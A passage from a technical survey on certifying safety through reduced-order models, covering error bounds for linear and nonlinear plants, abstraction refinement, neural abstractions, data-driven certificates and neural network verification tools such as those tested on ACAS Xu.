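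The difference matters most near the edge of the safe region. Suppose the full room model reaches at most 25.9 °C and the limit is 26 °C. A reduced model with an error bound of 0.2 °C can prove that the medicines are safe only if its own maximum is at most 25.8 °C, but that maximum could be as high as 26.1 °C. Containment has no fixed margin to subtract, so an abstraction with fine enough cells around 26 °C might succeed. However, if the reduced model's output exceeds the limit by more than the error bound, an engineer can prove the full model unsafe from the reduced model alone. With an abstraction, the engineer must first replay the violation on the full model.

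When a check fails, raising the order of a linear model improves its accuracy for all inputs, including those unrelated to the failure. Refinement instead adds detail only around the failed proof, which can leave most of the model very crude, as with the six modes for a robot on a grid of any size. However, the resulting abstraction is built for one specification, and a new one may need different clusters, whereas the error bound of a reduced model holds for any limit on the same outputs.

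Distance also requires numerical outputs, so that a small error is meaningful. In the five-state example, closeness between state 3 and state 4 has no meaning. Temperatures in a heated room can be close, and order reduction has a big advantage there because it removes variables. A grid over all 49 temperatures of the living-room model is far too large to use, and refinement is little help if the proof needs fine cells in most of those dimensions. It therefore makes sense to reduce such a model to a few variables first, tighten the limits by δ, and then refine a grid over the remaining variables.

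An engineer can also turn a distance into containment. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022), in *Neural Abstractions*, do this for a system x' = f(x). They train a small neural network N to imitate f and prove that |f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the region of interest. The abstraction is then

```
x' = N(x) + d,    where d can be anything with |d| ≤ ε
```

Every trajectory of the original is also a trajectory of this model, because the two equations agree along it when d = f(x) − N(x), which is never larger than ε. The bound ε applies to the difference between the rates of change, not between the outputs, so the spread of possible outputs can grow with time.

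Abate and colleagues also use counterexamples, but to build the model. If a solver finds a point x where the error exceeds ε, they add it and other nearby points to the training data and retrain the network. *Compositional abstraction refinement for control synthesis* (2017) cites another hybrid of the two traditions, a method that refines an abstraction until it satisfies a relation similar to approximate bisimulation.

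### What refinement needs from the original

An engineer needs the full-order model, or some other source of information about it, to compute an error bound. Once the bound is proved, they can check any number of specifications on the reduced model without using the full one. With refinement, they need the full model again every time a check fails, because they can only tell whether the counterexample is real by checking it against the full model.

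The replay is also demanding because it must determine whether any starting state in the first cluster can lead along this path. A program can work with all of those states at once if the system is finite or its equations are known, but a physical machine can only be run from one state at a time. One run that reaches the unsafe region confirms the counterexample, but even a thousand runs that don't reach the region can't refute the counterexample, because another starting state might lead there.

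Simulation has the same weakness even when the equations are known. Jha's *Numerical Simulation guided Lazy Abstraction Refinement for Nonlinear Hybrid Automata* uses simulated trajectories to confirm counterexamples. Each simulation has a small numerical error, so the confirmation is valid only if the system would still make the same switches after a disturbance of that size.

Peper and colleagues also build abstractions purely from samples. For the mountain car, they drew about 1.4 million random states and recorded where each one went. With 99% confidence, the transitions they missed have a combined probability below 1% under uniform sampling. But the missed transitions could include one into an unsafe cell, and the proof that a "safe" result for the abstraction also holds for the original system requires the abstraction to contain every transition.

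If the original behaves randomly, a single path may not be enough to show a violation. Suppose the specification allows at most a 1% chance of failure. One failing run doesn't violate it, so a counterexample has to be a collection of failing runs whose probabilities add up to more than 1%. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) studies systems that combine choices with chance, and shows that the simple forms of counterexample proposed earlier, including paths and trees, are not sufficient for all safety properties of this kind. The tool then has to replay a whole branching structure on the original, with the correct probabilities, before it can determine what to split.

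## Bounding the error for nonlinear plants and plants known only from data

For a linear plant, one simulated impulse response is enough to bound the reduction error for every input. This doesn't work for a nonlinear plant, because its response to two inputs together isn't the sum of its responses to each. Engineers instead usually bound the error that the simplified model adds in a single time step, then work out how later steps enlarge or shrink it.

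### How errors build up

Let F be the rule by which the full-order model computes its next state, and F̂ the simplified model's version of that rule. After some steps the full-order model is in state x, while the simplified model predicts x̂. Two constants determine how far apart they can drift:

- r is the largest factor by which one step of the full-order model can stretch the distance between two states under the same input. (It is unrelated to the order r of a reduced model.)
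- d is the largest error the simplified model can make in one step from a correct starting state.

Adding and subtracting F(x̂, u) gives

```
|F(x,u) − F̂(x̂,u)|  ≤  |F(x,u) − F(x̂,u)|  +  |F(x̂,u) − F̂(x̂,u)|

next error  ≤  r × present error  +  d
```

If both models start in the same state, the error after k steps is at most d(1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)). For d = 0.001 this gives the following bounds:

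| Steps | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.0099 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.1 | 138 |

With r = 0.9 the bound never exceeds d/(1 − r) = 0.01, but with r = 1.1 it passes 100 within 100 steps. In the second case, making the simplified model ten times as accurate delays the bound from reaching any given large value by only about 24 steps. A guarantee over long times therefore requires dynamics in which errors shrink over time, as they do in stable linear plants.

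The value of r depends on how we measure distance. In one stable linear plant, x1 becomes 0.5x1 + x2 at each step and x2 becomes 0.5x2. With ordinary distance r is 1.21, so the recursion gives a growing bound even though the errors die out. If we count errors in x2 ten times as much as errors in x1, r falls to 0.55. Every stable linear plant has some weighting that brings r below 1.

A nonlinear plant may have no r below 1. If the plant has two resting states, like a light switch, r can't be below 1 on a region that contains both, because the distance between them never shrinks. The engineer then has to restrict the proof to a smaller region or a short time, or add feedback that pulls the plant back towards the prediction.

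In continuous time, if the error grows at a rate of at most L times its current size, plus ε, Grönwall's inequality bounds the error at time t by ε(e^(Lt) − 1)/L. Köhler and colleagues' scalar error equation for linear plants has the same structure, but with a decaying term in place of the growing one.

### Proper orthogonal decomposition

To use the recursion, an engineer first needs a simplified model. Balanced truncation relies on Gramians, which have no equally simple counterpart for nonlinear plants. A common alternative, proper orthogonal decomposition (POD), finds the important directions from simulations:

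1. Simulate the full-order model x' = f(x, u) for a range of inputs and save the state at many moments. These saved states are the snapshots.
2. Put the snapshots side by side as the columns of a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition.
3. Keep the directions with the largest singular values as the columns of a matrix V.
4. Replace x by V xr and project the equations onto the same directions, which gives xr' = Vᵀ f(V xr, u).

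These directions give the smallest total squared error on the snapshots possible with that number of directions, and this total equals the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. But it covers only the simulations that the engineer ran, so it does not bound the error for a new input.

POD also ranks directions by how much the state moves along them, regardless of what that movement causes. If x2 never exceeds 0.001 in the snapshots and x1' = −x1 + 1000 x2, POD would probably discard x2, even though x2 can shift x1 by 1.

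The reduced equations may also take as long to compute as the original ones, because evaluating f(V xr, u) still involves every full-order equation. *Nonlinear model reduction for transport-dominated problems* (Hesthaven, Peherstorfer and Unger, 2026) calls this the lifting bottleneck and describes how to avoid it with empirical interpolation. Empirical interpolation introduces a further approximation, which an error bound has to include.

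### Bounds from the residual

Reduced-basis methods use a small set of directions to make predictions and give an error bound for each one. Engineers use them for physical models with adjustable parameters, such as the conductivity of a wall. The simplest case is a steady state, where the full-order model is a set of linear equations Ax = b.

Put the reduced solution x̂ into the full equations. They won't balance exactly, and the amount left over, b − Ax̂, is the residual. The error e = x − x̂ satisfies Ae = residual. Now suppose that vᵀAv is at least α|v|² for every vector v, where α is a positive number called the coercivity constant. Then

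```
α |e|²  ≤  eᵀ A e  =  eᵀ (residual)  ≤  |e| |residual|

|e|  ≤  |residual| / α
```

If the residual is 0.001 and α is 0.1, the error is at most 0.01. The calculation is the same as d/(1 − r) in the recursion, with α in place of 1 − r.

The engineer can compute the residual without solving the full-order model, but also needs a value for α. *Convergence analysis for a tree-based nonlinear reduced basis method* (2025) assumes that a lower bound on α is easy to compute. An estimate above the true α makes the error bound unsound, while one that is too low only loosens it.

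Plants that change over time need a residual at every time step. For heat flow and similar processes, *A Tree-Based Localized Reduced Basis Method for Parametrized Parabolic PDEs* (2026) replaces α with a related quantity, the inf-sup constant. A lower bound on this constant generally has no formula, so a separate numerical procedure has to compute it.

*Certified Reduced-Order Surrogates and Stability Margins in Viscous Incompressible Flow* (2026) bounds the error of reduced models of fluid flow, which is nonlinear. It combines the residual with limits on how strongly the nonlinear terms can amplify an error, then applies Grönwall's inequality. It computes one of these limits from the size of the reduced solution. The bound is fully computable, but it can grow exponentially over a long time, like the recursion with r above 1.

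Residual bounds suit a designer who wants to try thousands of parameter values and know how far to trust each result. But each residual is computed for a single run, while a safety check has to cover every allowed input. Hesthaven and colleagues describe a greedy procedure that evaluates an error indicator at many candidate parameters and adds a full simulation where the indicator is largest. This improves the model but leaves the parameters between the candidates unchecked. To prove safety, the engineer needs the largest one-step error over a whole region, which is the d in the recursion.

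### When a few directions are not enough

POD and reduced-basis methods approximate every state by a weighted sum of a few fixed directions. For n directions, the Kolmogorov width is the error in the worst-approximated state when the directions are chosen to make that error as small as possible. *Performance bounds for Reduced Order Models with Application to Parametric Transport* (2023) notes that this width is a lower bound on the error of every reduced model that relies on such sums. With n fixed, better training data or a better algorithm can't reduce the error below it.

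The width shrinks exponentially with n for some diffusion problems, such as heat spreading through a wall, but Hesthaven and colleagues report that it shrinks no faster than 1/√n for some waves and travelling fronts. Ignoring constant factors, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about five directions if the width falls like e^(−n), and 10,000 if it falls like 1/√n.

For example, suppose a narrow pulse moves along a pipe through 100 positions that don't overlap, and each of the 100 snapshots is scaled to length 1. The snapshots are perpendicular to each other, so any 50 directions can capture at most 50 of the 100 units of total squared length. At least one snapshot therefore loses at least half its squared length, which is an error of at least 0.71. Yet a single number, the position of the pulse, describes every snapshot exactly.

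Nonlinear reduction methods use this, for example by letting the directions move with the pulse. Their error can fall below the Kolmogorov width, but Hesthaven and colleagues point out that many standard stability arguments don't carry over directly. This makes the plants that most need these methods harder to certify.

As a practical test, *Overcoming slowly decaying Kolmogorov n-width by transport maps* (2019) recommends checking how fast the squared POD singular values decay, and warns that in transport problems they often decay very slowly. But the n-width concerns the whole state, so a specification about one output, such as the average temperature in the pipe, may still allow a much smaller model.

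### Neural abstractions

Abate and colleagues' neural abstractions provide an error bound of this kind for a whole region. They replace the plant's equation x' = f(x) with a neural network N plus a disturbance of size up to ε.

The network makes the check easier because its neurons are ReLUs, each of which either passes on its input or outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is a linear function plus a constant. It therefore divides the region into polyhedra with linear dynamics in each, which SpaceEx can analyse.

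Abate and colleagues compared this approach with Flow\*, an established reachability tool for nonlinear models:

| Model | Time horizon | Flow\* | Neural abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.5 | 1.3 s | 215 s |
| Steam governor | 2.0 | 62 s | 219 s |
| Exponential | 1.0 | failed after 1,034 s | 308 s |
| Water tank | 2.0 | no result | 49 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 1.4 | no result | 19 s |
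| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 1.5 | no result | 59 s |

Flow\* was much faster on the jet engine but couldn't handle the last three models, whose equations contain roots. The water level, for example, follows x' = 1.5 − √x. The slope of √x is infinite at zero, so no finite L exists for a region that includes an empty tank, and Grönwall's inequality gives no bound. A neural abstraction needs only the size of the mismatch, which stays finite.

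All these horizons are short, and the disturbance still accumulates over time. Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023) compared three types of network in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* and found that a smaller ε helps but takes more computation. On the second non-Lipschitz model, the average error bound, summed over the two variables, was 1.97 for a piecewise constant network, 0.12 for a piecewise linear one and 0.08 for a smooth one. Computing the reach set over a one-second horizon took about 16, 4 and 266 seconds respectively. The piecewise constant network was slower than the piecewise linear one, probably because its large disturbance spread the reach set over more pieces.

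Edwards and colleagues also certify a separate, smaller error for each piece. This helped them handle a water-tank model with six variables, for which the whole procedure took seven minutes on average. Before this refinement, the certified error was 1.30, or about 0.22 per variable. Over the one-second horizon, an error of 0.22 can shift an undamped variable by 22% of its range.

Certifying the mismatch took most of the time for the six-variable model. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) speeds up this step by dividing the region into boxes. In each box, they replace f with a linear function plus a proven limit on the remainder, and a neural network verifier compares N with this replacement. If the verifier reports a point where the mismatch is too large, they evaluate the true f there. If the true mismatch is small enough, the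 counterexample is spurious and they split the box. This extended the method to seven dimensions and considerably larger networks.

Seven state variables is still a small number. A neural abstraction simplifies the plant's equations but keeps all its state variables, so for a plant with hundreds of them, an engineer would first have to remove most by another method and bound the resulting error separately.

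### A certificate from noise-free data

All the bounds so far require the plant's equations. In *Model Order Reduction from Data with Certification*, Samari, Nejati and Lavaei (2025) instead build a reduced model and its error bound from measurements of a linear plant whose matrices A and B are unknown. Their method needs two recordings that start from the same state, one with the input held at zero. Both must include noise-free measurements of every state variable and its rate of change. Together, they must contain enough varied motion to determine how the plant behaves in every direction.

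The two models receive different inputs. An interface function computes the plant's input by taking the reduced model's input ur and adding feedback on the difference between the measured state and the prediction. This feedback makes the plant follow the reduced model, so the engineer can choose much of the reduced model freely. The guarantee holds only with this feedback, so it is more useful for designing a controller than for checking an existing one.

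The proof uses a simulation function S, a weighted squared distance between the plant's state and the prediction. It has to satisfy

```
α |y − yr|²  ≤  S        and        S'  ≤  −κ S + ρ |ur|²
```

Here κ is the rate at which errors decay in the plant under its feedback. If S starts at zero and |ur| never exceeds ū, then S never exceeds ρū²/κ, and the error is at most ū√(ρ/(ακ)).

The theorem printed by Samari and colleagues omits a square root over ρ/(ακ) in the error bound. For a motor model reduced from five states to one, their published constants give ρ/(ακ) = 0.073 and ū = 10. They report an error bound of 0.073 × 10 = 0.73, but their definition supports only √0.073 × 10 = 2.70. The motor's first three states have to stay inside a box with sides of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. A proof that uses the reduced model has to shrink this box by the error bound on each side, and a bound of 0.25 is enough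 to leave nothing, so neither bound can prove that the motor is safe. All 30 simulated runs did stay inside the box. For a spacecraft that has to reach a square with sides of 1, the corrected bound is at least 1.47 instead of the reported 0.36.

### A certificate from noisy data

A second method covers nonlinear plants and needs only one recording. Samari, Sandberg and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Model Order Reduction of Nonlinear Systems with Noisy Data*, assume the following about the plant and the data:

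- Sensors measure every state variable exactly. Noise affects only the rates of change, and the engineer knows a limit on its total energy.
- The engineer has a list of functions, the dictionary, that contains every nonlinear term in the plant's equations. If some terms are missing, the engineer knows a limit on their size.
- The input enters the equations linearly, through a constant matrix.
- The recording is varied enough to separate the effects of the inputs and all the dictionary terms. This takes at least as many samples as there are inputs and dictionary entries combined.

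The engineer can check the last condition using the recording. The limits on the noise and on the missing terms must come from other sources, such as the sensor's specifications and the physics of the plant.

In return, the certificate covers every plant consistent with the data and these limits. If the real plant is one of them, the bound includes modelling error as well as reduction error, because the reduced model is compared directly with the plant, without an intermediate full-order model. The basic version excludes outside disturbances, but Samari and colleagues describe how to include a bounded disturbance.

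The error bound now has an extra term, η, for the noise and the nonlinear motion that the feedback can't cancel:

```
|y − yr|  ≤  √( S(0)/α + (ρ ū² + η)/(α κ) )
```

The main example is a chain of electronic inverters with 20 states. The reduced model has one state and was built from 700 samples. The voltage x1 has to stay between −1 and 2, and the distance between the plant and the reduced model is guaranteed to be at most 2.5084.

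This bound is too large to prove that specification, which requires x1 to stay between −1 and 2. Tightening both limits by 2.5 would raise the lower limit to 1.5 and reduce the upper limit to −0.5, leaving no allowed values. Samari and colleagues instead kept the original range for the reduced model, so the theorem guarantees only that x1 stays between about −3.5 and 4.5. In all 50 simulated runs, x1 stayed within the original range, but that doesn't prove it will in every run.

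Cleaner data wouldn't solve the problem, because the bound is still about 2.2 with the noise terms set to zero and the other published constants unchanged. Most of the bound comes from the nonlinear terms.

The bound is so large partly because it covers the distance across all 20 states, while the specification concerns only x1. The published settings imply that the reduced model's one state is essentially a copy of x1 and that the model predicts zero for the other 19. Each of those 19 states can reach 0.25, so together they can contribute 0.25 × √19 = 1.09 to the distance. Because x1' = −x1 + u, the controller acts on x1 directly, which probably explains why the runs stayed safe. A separate bound on the error in x1 might well prove the specification.

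In a second example, a vehicle model with 12 states has to travel back and forth between two places while avoiding obstacles. The error bound is 1.63. Such a bound could support a proof if the planned route stayed at least that far from every obstacle and the reduced model stopped at least that far inside each destination.

Both methods also become slow for large plants. Samari and colleagues estimate that the nonlinear one is practical only up to a few hundred dictionary entries.

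### Choosing the order by what safety needs

An engineer usually fixes the order of a reduced model in advance. But a model that is accurate enough in the middle of the safe region may be too crude near its edge. Asadi and Sharma (2026), in *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control*, let the controller choose the order again at every time step:

1. Measure the full state and start with the lowest order that gives good performance.
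2. Plan several steps ahead on the reduced model. Compute the first step with the full-order model as well, which gives the exact error after one step, and bound the later errors with the recursion.
3. Accept the plan only if it stays safe under the worst error within these bounds. It must also end in a region where a known backup controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely.
4. If no plan passes, raise the order by one and try again. At full order the reduction error is zero.

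If every order fails, the controller carries out the rest of the last accepted plan and then switches to the backup controller.

In the test, the plant has 160 states, and the length of the state vector must not exceed 1. The growth factor r is 1.215, of which the linear part of the plant contributes 0.96 and the nonlinear terms about 0.25. With the linear part alone, errors would shrink over time. If the one-step error is at most d, the bound is 10.3d after the six planned steps and would be more than a billion times d after 100 steps.

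The method is safe over long times even though r is above 1, because the controller measures the state again at every step and every accepted plan ends in the backup region. The recursion only has to hold for six steps.

Choosing the order for performance alone gave order 1 throughout. A controller that used this order without error bounds repeatedly crossed the safety limit. The certified controller stayed safe by raising the order to 32 as the plant approached the limit, and lowered it again afterwards. Over 240 updates, its typical computing time was lower than that of a controller fixed at order 32 or one using the full model. At one critical step, the error bound rose with the order before it fell, so a larger model isn't always better and the controller has to check each order.

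The guarantee requires measurements of all 160 states, a full-order model that matches the plant exactly, and no disturbances. In a real plant, modelling error would make even the first step uncertain, and the recursion would then amplify that error along with the reduction error.

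## Checking a neural network through a smaller one

A neural network's equations are fully known, including the value of every weight, so the network itself can serve as the full-order model. For a claim about the network alone, the only remaining errors are reduction error and rounding error.

Verifying a neural network usually means checking whether any input in a given region can push the output above a limit c. In a ReLU network, each neuron is either active or outputs zero, so 300 neurons can form up to 2^300 patterns, each with its own linear function. The problem is NP-complete even for simple networks and properties. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, therefore apply the refinement loop to the network. They merge neurons to get a smaller network, check that one, and split neurons again if the check produces a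 spurious counterexample.

### Merging neurons

Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, give a small example with one input x, which lies between 20 and 21:

```
h1 = ReLU(10x),    h2 = ReLU(x),    y = 3 h1 + 4 h2
```

The output is 34x, so it never exceeds 714. To merge the two neurons, take the larger of their incoming weights and add up their outgoing weights:

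```
h = ReLU(10x),    y' = 7h
```

The merged neuron's value is never smaller than that of either original, and the outgoing weights are positive, so y' is never smaller than y. Here y' = 70x, which lies between 1,400 and 1,470. If the limit is 1,500, y' always stays below it, so the original network is safe. If the limit is 800, the check returns a counterexample such as x = 20. The original gives only 680 for that input, so the counterexample is spurious and the neuron has to be split.

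This rule works only for neurons that raise the output when their value increases, so Elboher and colleagues first replace each hidden neuron with up to four copies. The copies have the same incoming weights but divide the original's outgoing weights among them, so that increasing any one copy either always raises the output or always lowers it. For copies that lower the output, the merged neuron takes the smaller incoming weight instead of the larger. The copying leaves the network's output unchanged but can quadruple the number of hidden neurons. Merging as many neurons as possible then leaves at most four in each hidden layer.

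The rule also works only if the values coming into the merged neurons are non-negative. ReLU outputs always are, but the network's inputs may not be. Suppose the incoming weights in the example were −10 and −1, and x were −1. The original output would be 3 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 34, but the merged neuron would have weight −1 and the output would be only 7. Elboher and colleagues state their lemma for all inputs, which is too general. An engineer can fix this by shifting the inputs so that they start at zero and adjusting the first layer's constant terms to match.

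Replaying a counterexample is much easier here than for a plant, because the checker returns a single input and running the original network once on it shows whether the violation is real. If it isn't, Elboher and colleagues look for the original neuron whose behavior on that input was most distorted by merging, and split it off. The loop always ends, because after enough splits the merged network is equivalent to the original.

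They tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 310 neurons, 300 of them hidden. They compared the verifier Marabou with and without merging, and allowed 20 hours per query:

| | Marabou alone | With merging |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance properties, solved out of 90 | 35 | 58 |
| Median time where both succeeded | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
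| Robustness to small input changes, solved out of 900 | 893 | 805 |
| Median time where both succeeded | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

On the robustness queries, merging was typically hundreds of times faster but solved 88 fewer queries. This is probably because a very coarse network is enough to solve the easy queries immediately, while the hard ones need many rounds of splitting. On the 90 collision-avoidance queries, the network that produced the final answer had 385 neurons on average, more than the original 310. Elboher and colleagues suggest that this network was still easier to check because many of the original neurons remained merged.

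### Later variants

In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) show that two copies of each neuron are enough, one that raises the output and one that lowers it. They add a second way to simplify the network, replacing a neuron with a constant. For a neuron that raises the output, the constant is an upper bound on its value over the inputs in question. Using a constant can be more accurate than merging two neurons with very different weights.

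On the ACAS Xu robustness queries, Elboher and colleagues' tool took on average 13 to 28 times as long as the new one. For the largest input changes, the new tool solved 886 of 900 queries within an hour each, while the older tool solved 327 with the better of its two settings. The new tool's final networks had 10% to 30% fewer hidden neurons than the originals, a modest reduction compared with what balanced truncation can achieve for linear plants.

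Cohen and colleagues try to avoid spurious counterexamples by raising the limit to account for what merging adds to the output. In the example, the merged network's output is at least 1,400 and the original's is at most 714, so merging adds at least 686. The limit for the merged network can therefore rise to 800 + 686 = 1,486. Its maximum output is 1,470, so the check now succeeds.

But the calculation starts from an upper bound of 714 on the original network's output, which already proves that the output stays below 800. In general, raising the limit can't prove anything that the bound on the original network hasn't already proved. Let l be the lower bound on the merged network's output and U the upper bound on the original's. If the merged network passes with a limit of c + l − U, then l ≤ c + l − U, so U ≤ c. Cohen and colleagues report that their tool finished 2,674 queries, compared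 with 1,618 for the method of Elboher and colleagues. The extra "safe" verdicts probably come from bounding the original network, which an engineer could do first without merging anything.

### A guaranteed distance between two networks

Developers routinely shrink networks by pruning, which deletes weights, or by distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. In *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) point out that verifying a network shrunk in these ways does not help verify the large one, because no formal link connects them. They also criticise the merging method because it builds the property into the network, so a new property needs a new abstraction.

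Xiang and Shao, in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, supply a link that works for any pair of networks with the same inputs and outputs. For a set U of inputs, they define

```
ρ = largest value of |Φ(x) − Φr(x)| over all x in U
```

where Φ is the original network and Φr the reduced one. To compute ρ, they join the two into one large network. Both halves receive the same input, and a final layer subtracts one output from the other. If the reduced network has fewer layers, extra ones pass its values along unchanged. A reachability tool then finds the largest output of the joint network. If the tool over-approximates, it returns a number above the true ρ, which is still safe to use.

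The joint network contains the original, so computing ρ takes more work than checking the original once. The method pays off when a safety check needs the network many times, as in a control loop. At each sampling time, the procedure has four steps:

1. Compute all the measurements that the plant could produce at that moment.
2. Pass this set through the reduced network.
3. Enlarge the resulting set of control signals by the guaranteed distance.
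4. Compute every state that the plant can reach under these signals before the next sampling time.

Xiang and Shao tested the method on adaptive cruise control, where a neural network has to keep a car at a safe distance when the car ahead brakes. They replaced a network with five hidden layers of 20 neurons each with one that had two layers of five neurons each, for which ρ = 1.0234. Computing the reach set over 300 sampling intervals, or three seconds of driving, took 1.099 seconds with the smaller network and 12.355 seconds with the original. They treat calculating ρ as a one-time step, separate from these runs.

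The procedure has two mistakes. In step 3, Xiang and Shao enlarge the set by only ρ/2, although their definition requires ρ. For example, if the original network always outputs 1 and the reduced one always outputs 0, then ρ = 1, and enlarging the set {0} by 1/2 doesn't reach 1. The algorithm also never checks that the measurements stay inside U, the only region where ρ is valid.

Both are easy to correct, and the cruise control verdict probably still holds after the first correction. A rough calculation that ignores the controller's reactions puts the possible reduction in the safety margin from the missing half of ρ at about 3.5 metres after three seconds. The cars start at least 83 metres apart, and the required distance at their starting speed is about 52 metres.

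### A continuous network and its discrete counterpart

The stand-in doesn't have to be smaller. A residual network, or ResNet, adds a correction f(u) to its input u. A neural ODE uses the same f as a rate of change and follows the resulting motion for one unit of time:

```
ResNet:        y = u + f(u)
Neural ODE:    x' = f(x),   x(0) = u,   output x(1)
```

Solving the neural ODE over the whole unit of time in a single step gives the ResNet. In *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025) use a Taylor expansion to bound the difference between the two models' outputs. For each variable, the error equals the corresponding entry of ½ f'(x) f(x) at some unknown point along the trajectory, where f' is the matrix of derivatives of f. They compute the set of states that the neural ODE can pass through and bound this expression over that set. Adding the error bound to the output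 set of either model gives a set that contains every output of the other, so any property proved for this larger set also holds for the other model.

In an example with five variables, the error is at most 0.064 in any variable. An earlier formula that uses only the largest growth rate gives a bound of 0.64, which is too large to prove the safety property. The new bound is small enough to prove it in both directions.

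It is less clear that the method saves any work, and Sayed and colleagues report no computing times. In both directions, the method begins by computing everything the neural ODE can reach, including its outputs. Someone who wants to verify the neural ODE therefore has its output set before using the ResNet. For someone who wants to verify the ResNet, the method avoids a separate analysis of it, but the ResNet applies f only once and is usually easier to analyse than the neural ODE. The error bound seems most useful when someone has already verified the neural ODE and wants to deploy the ResNet.

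### Balanced truncation during training

Some neural networks contain linear state-space models, which balanced truncation was designed to reduce. Developers use these networks for long sequences such as text and audio. Each state-space layer has matrices A, B and C like those of a plant model, but it updates its state in discrete steps.

Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, truncate these layers during training. At a few early points, they compute each layer's Hankel singular values and keep just enough states to retain a chosen share of the values' sum, such as 90%. They put the smaller matrices back into the network and continue training.

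On CIFAR10, a set of small images, this cut the average number of states per layer from 384 to about 93. Accuracy, averaged over the best three of five runs, was 85.7%, compared with 86.5% for the full network and 81.8% for a network that had 93 states from the start. Training was 1.5 times as fast as the full network's. On other tasks, such as matching related articles, small networks already did about as well as large ones, so there was little to gain.

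The classical theorem covers one linear layer at the moment of truncation. If the original and truncated layers receive the same inputs and start from a zero state, the H-infinity error of the output is at most twice the sum of the discarded singular values. This bound can still be large. If the discarded values make up a tenth of the sum of all the singular values, the bound allows an error of up to a fifth of that sum, and that sum can be many times larger than the layer's strongest response.

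The theorem doesn't cover the trained network as a whole. Nonlinear functions separate the layers, and any error in an early layer passes through all the later ones. If each later layer can double an error, an error in the first of six layers can grow 32-fold. Training also continues after the truncation and changes every matrix, so the finished network has no full-order original from which to define a reduction error. Chahine and colleagues prove a limit on how far a singular value can move in one training step, but they say that theory can't guarantee that weak states stay weak. Weak states mostly stayed weak in their experiments, which is good evidence that the method can save computing time but doesn't establish a safety bound.

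### How large a network can tools verify?

A yearly competition compares the leading verifiers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on 25 sets of problems, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list thirteen tools. The networks in both years range from ACAS Xu, with about 13,000 parameters, to VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, but Kimi K2, a language model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

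The comparison with VGG-16 overstates what the verifiers can do. A tool that enters a problem set doesn't necessarily solve it, and a typical problem is only to determine whether small changes to one image can change its label. The difficulty also depends heavily on the size of those changes. Liu and colleagues ran Marabou on a digit classifier with just 512 hidden neurons. It solved all 25 queries when each pixel could change by 0.02, but only seven when each could change by 0.05, even with ten hours per query. With merging and constants, it solved 20 of the 25 queries at 0.05.

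It is an open question whether merging would help the best current tools. Liu and colleagues tested it with Marabou and another verifier, Planet, neither of which is among the ranked tools of 2025 or 2026. The winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, keeps every neuron. It bounds each neuron's output between two linear functions, carries these bounds through the network, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Another tool, NNV, includes a method that scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

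Rounding leaves another gap, because many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, while a computer runs the network with finite precision. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the limit can appear or disappear depending on how the software does the arithmetic. An engineer should therefore leave a small margin for rounding or use a verifier that accounts for it.

### What a proof about the network leaves out

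Even a verifier that could handle a trillion parameters would prove only which outputs follow from which inputs. One of the ACAS Xu properties is that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away. Proving this doesn't establish that the two aircraft will never collide. That also depends on facts outside the network's weights, namely how quickly the aircraft turn, whether the sensors are accurate, and whether the aircraft follows the advice.

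Kaulen and colleagues make the same distinction in describing CORA, a tool that handles both kinds of problem. In open-loop verification, CORA checks the outputs of the network alone, as in the competition. In closed-loop verification, the network controls a system with its own equations, such as a car that has to keep a safe distance for some time. The cruise control proof is closed-loop. It covers the distance between the cars only because Xiang and Shao included equations for each car's position, speed and acceleration. Those equations reintroduce modelling error, so the real cars may still come too close even if the analysis of the network is correct.

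## Certifying a learned world model for one fixed policy

Often there are no equations for an agent's environment, only records of what happened when the agent acted. An engineer can learn a small world model from these records and check the agent on it, but needs a bound on the difference between the model and the environment. This bound is easier to get when the agent's policy is fixed, because the model has to be accurate only in the situations that policy leads to.

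### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of an agent in an uncertain environment. It consists of states, actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s' | s, a) of moving from s to each possible next state s' after action a. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Once the policy is fixed, the only remaining uncertainty comes from chance, so quantities such as the probability of a failure within 1,000 steps have definite values.

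Much of the theory uses discounting, which gives less weight to later events. With a discount factor γ below 1, a failure at step t counts as γ^t instead of 1. For γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 counts as 0.37 and one at step 500 as 0.0066. The failure value V(s) is the average of this count over all runs that start in s.

If there are only a few thousand states, a program can compute V by value iteration. It gives failure states the value 1 and all others 0, then repeatedly replaces the value of each non-failure state with γ times the average value of its successors. A robot's positions and speeds are continuous, so the program first needs a finite model.

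### From a trained policy to a finite model

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, build such a model and bound its error as follows:
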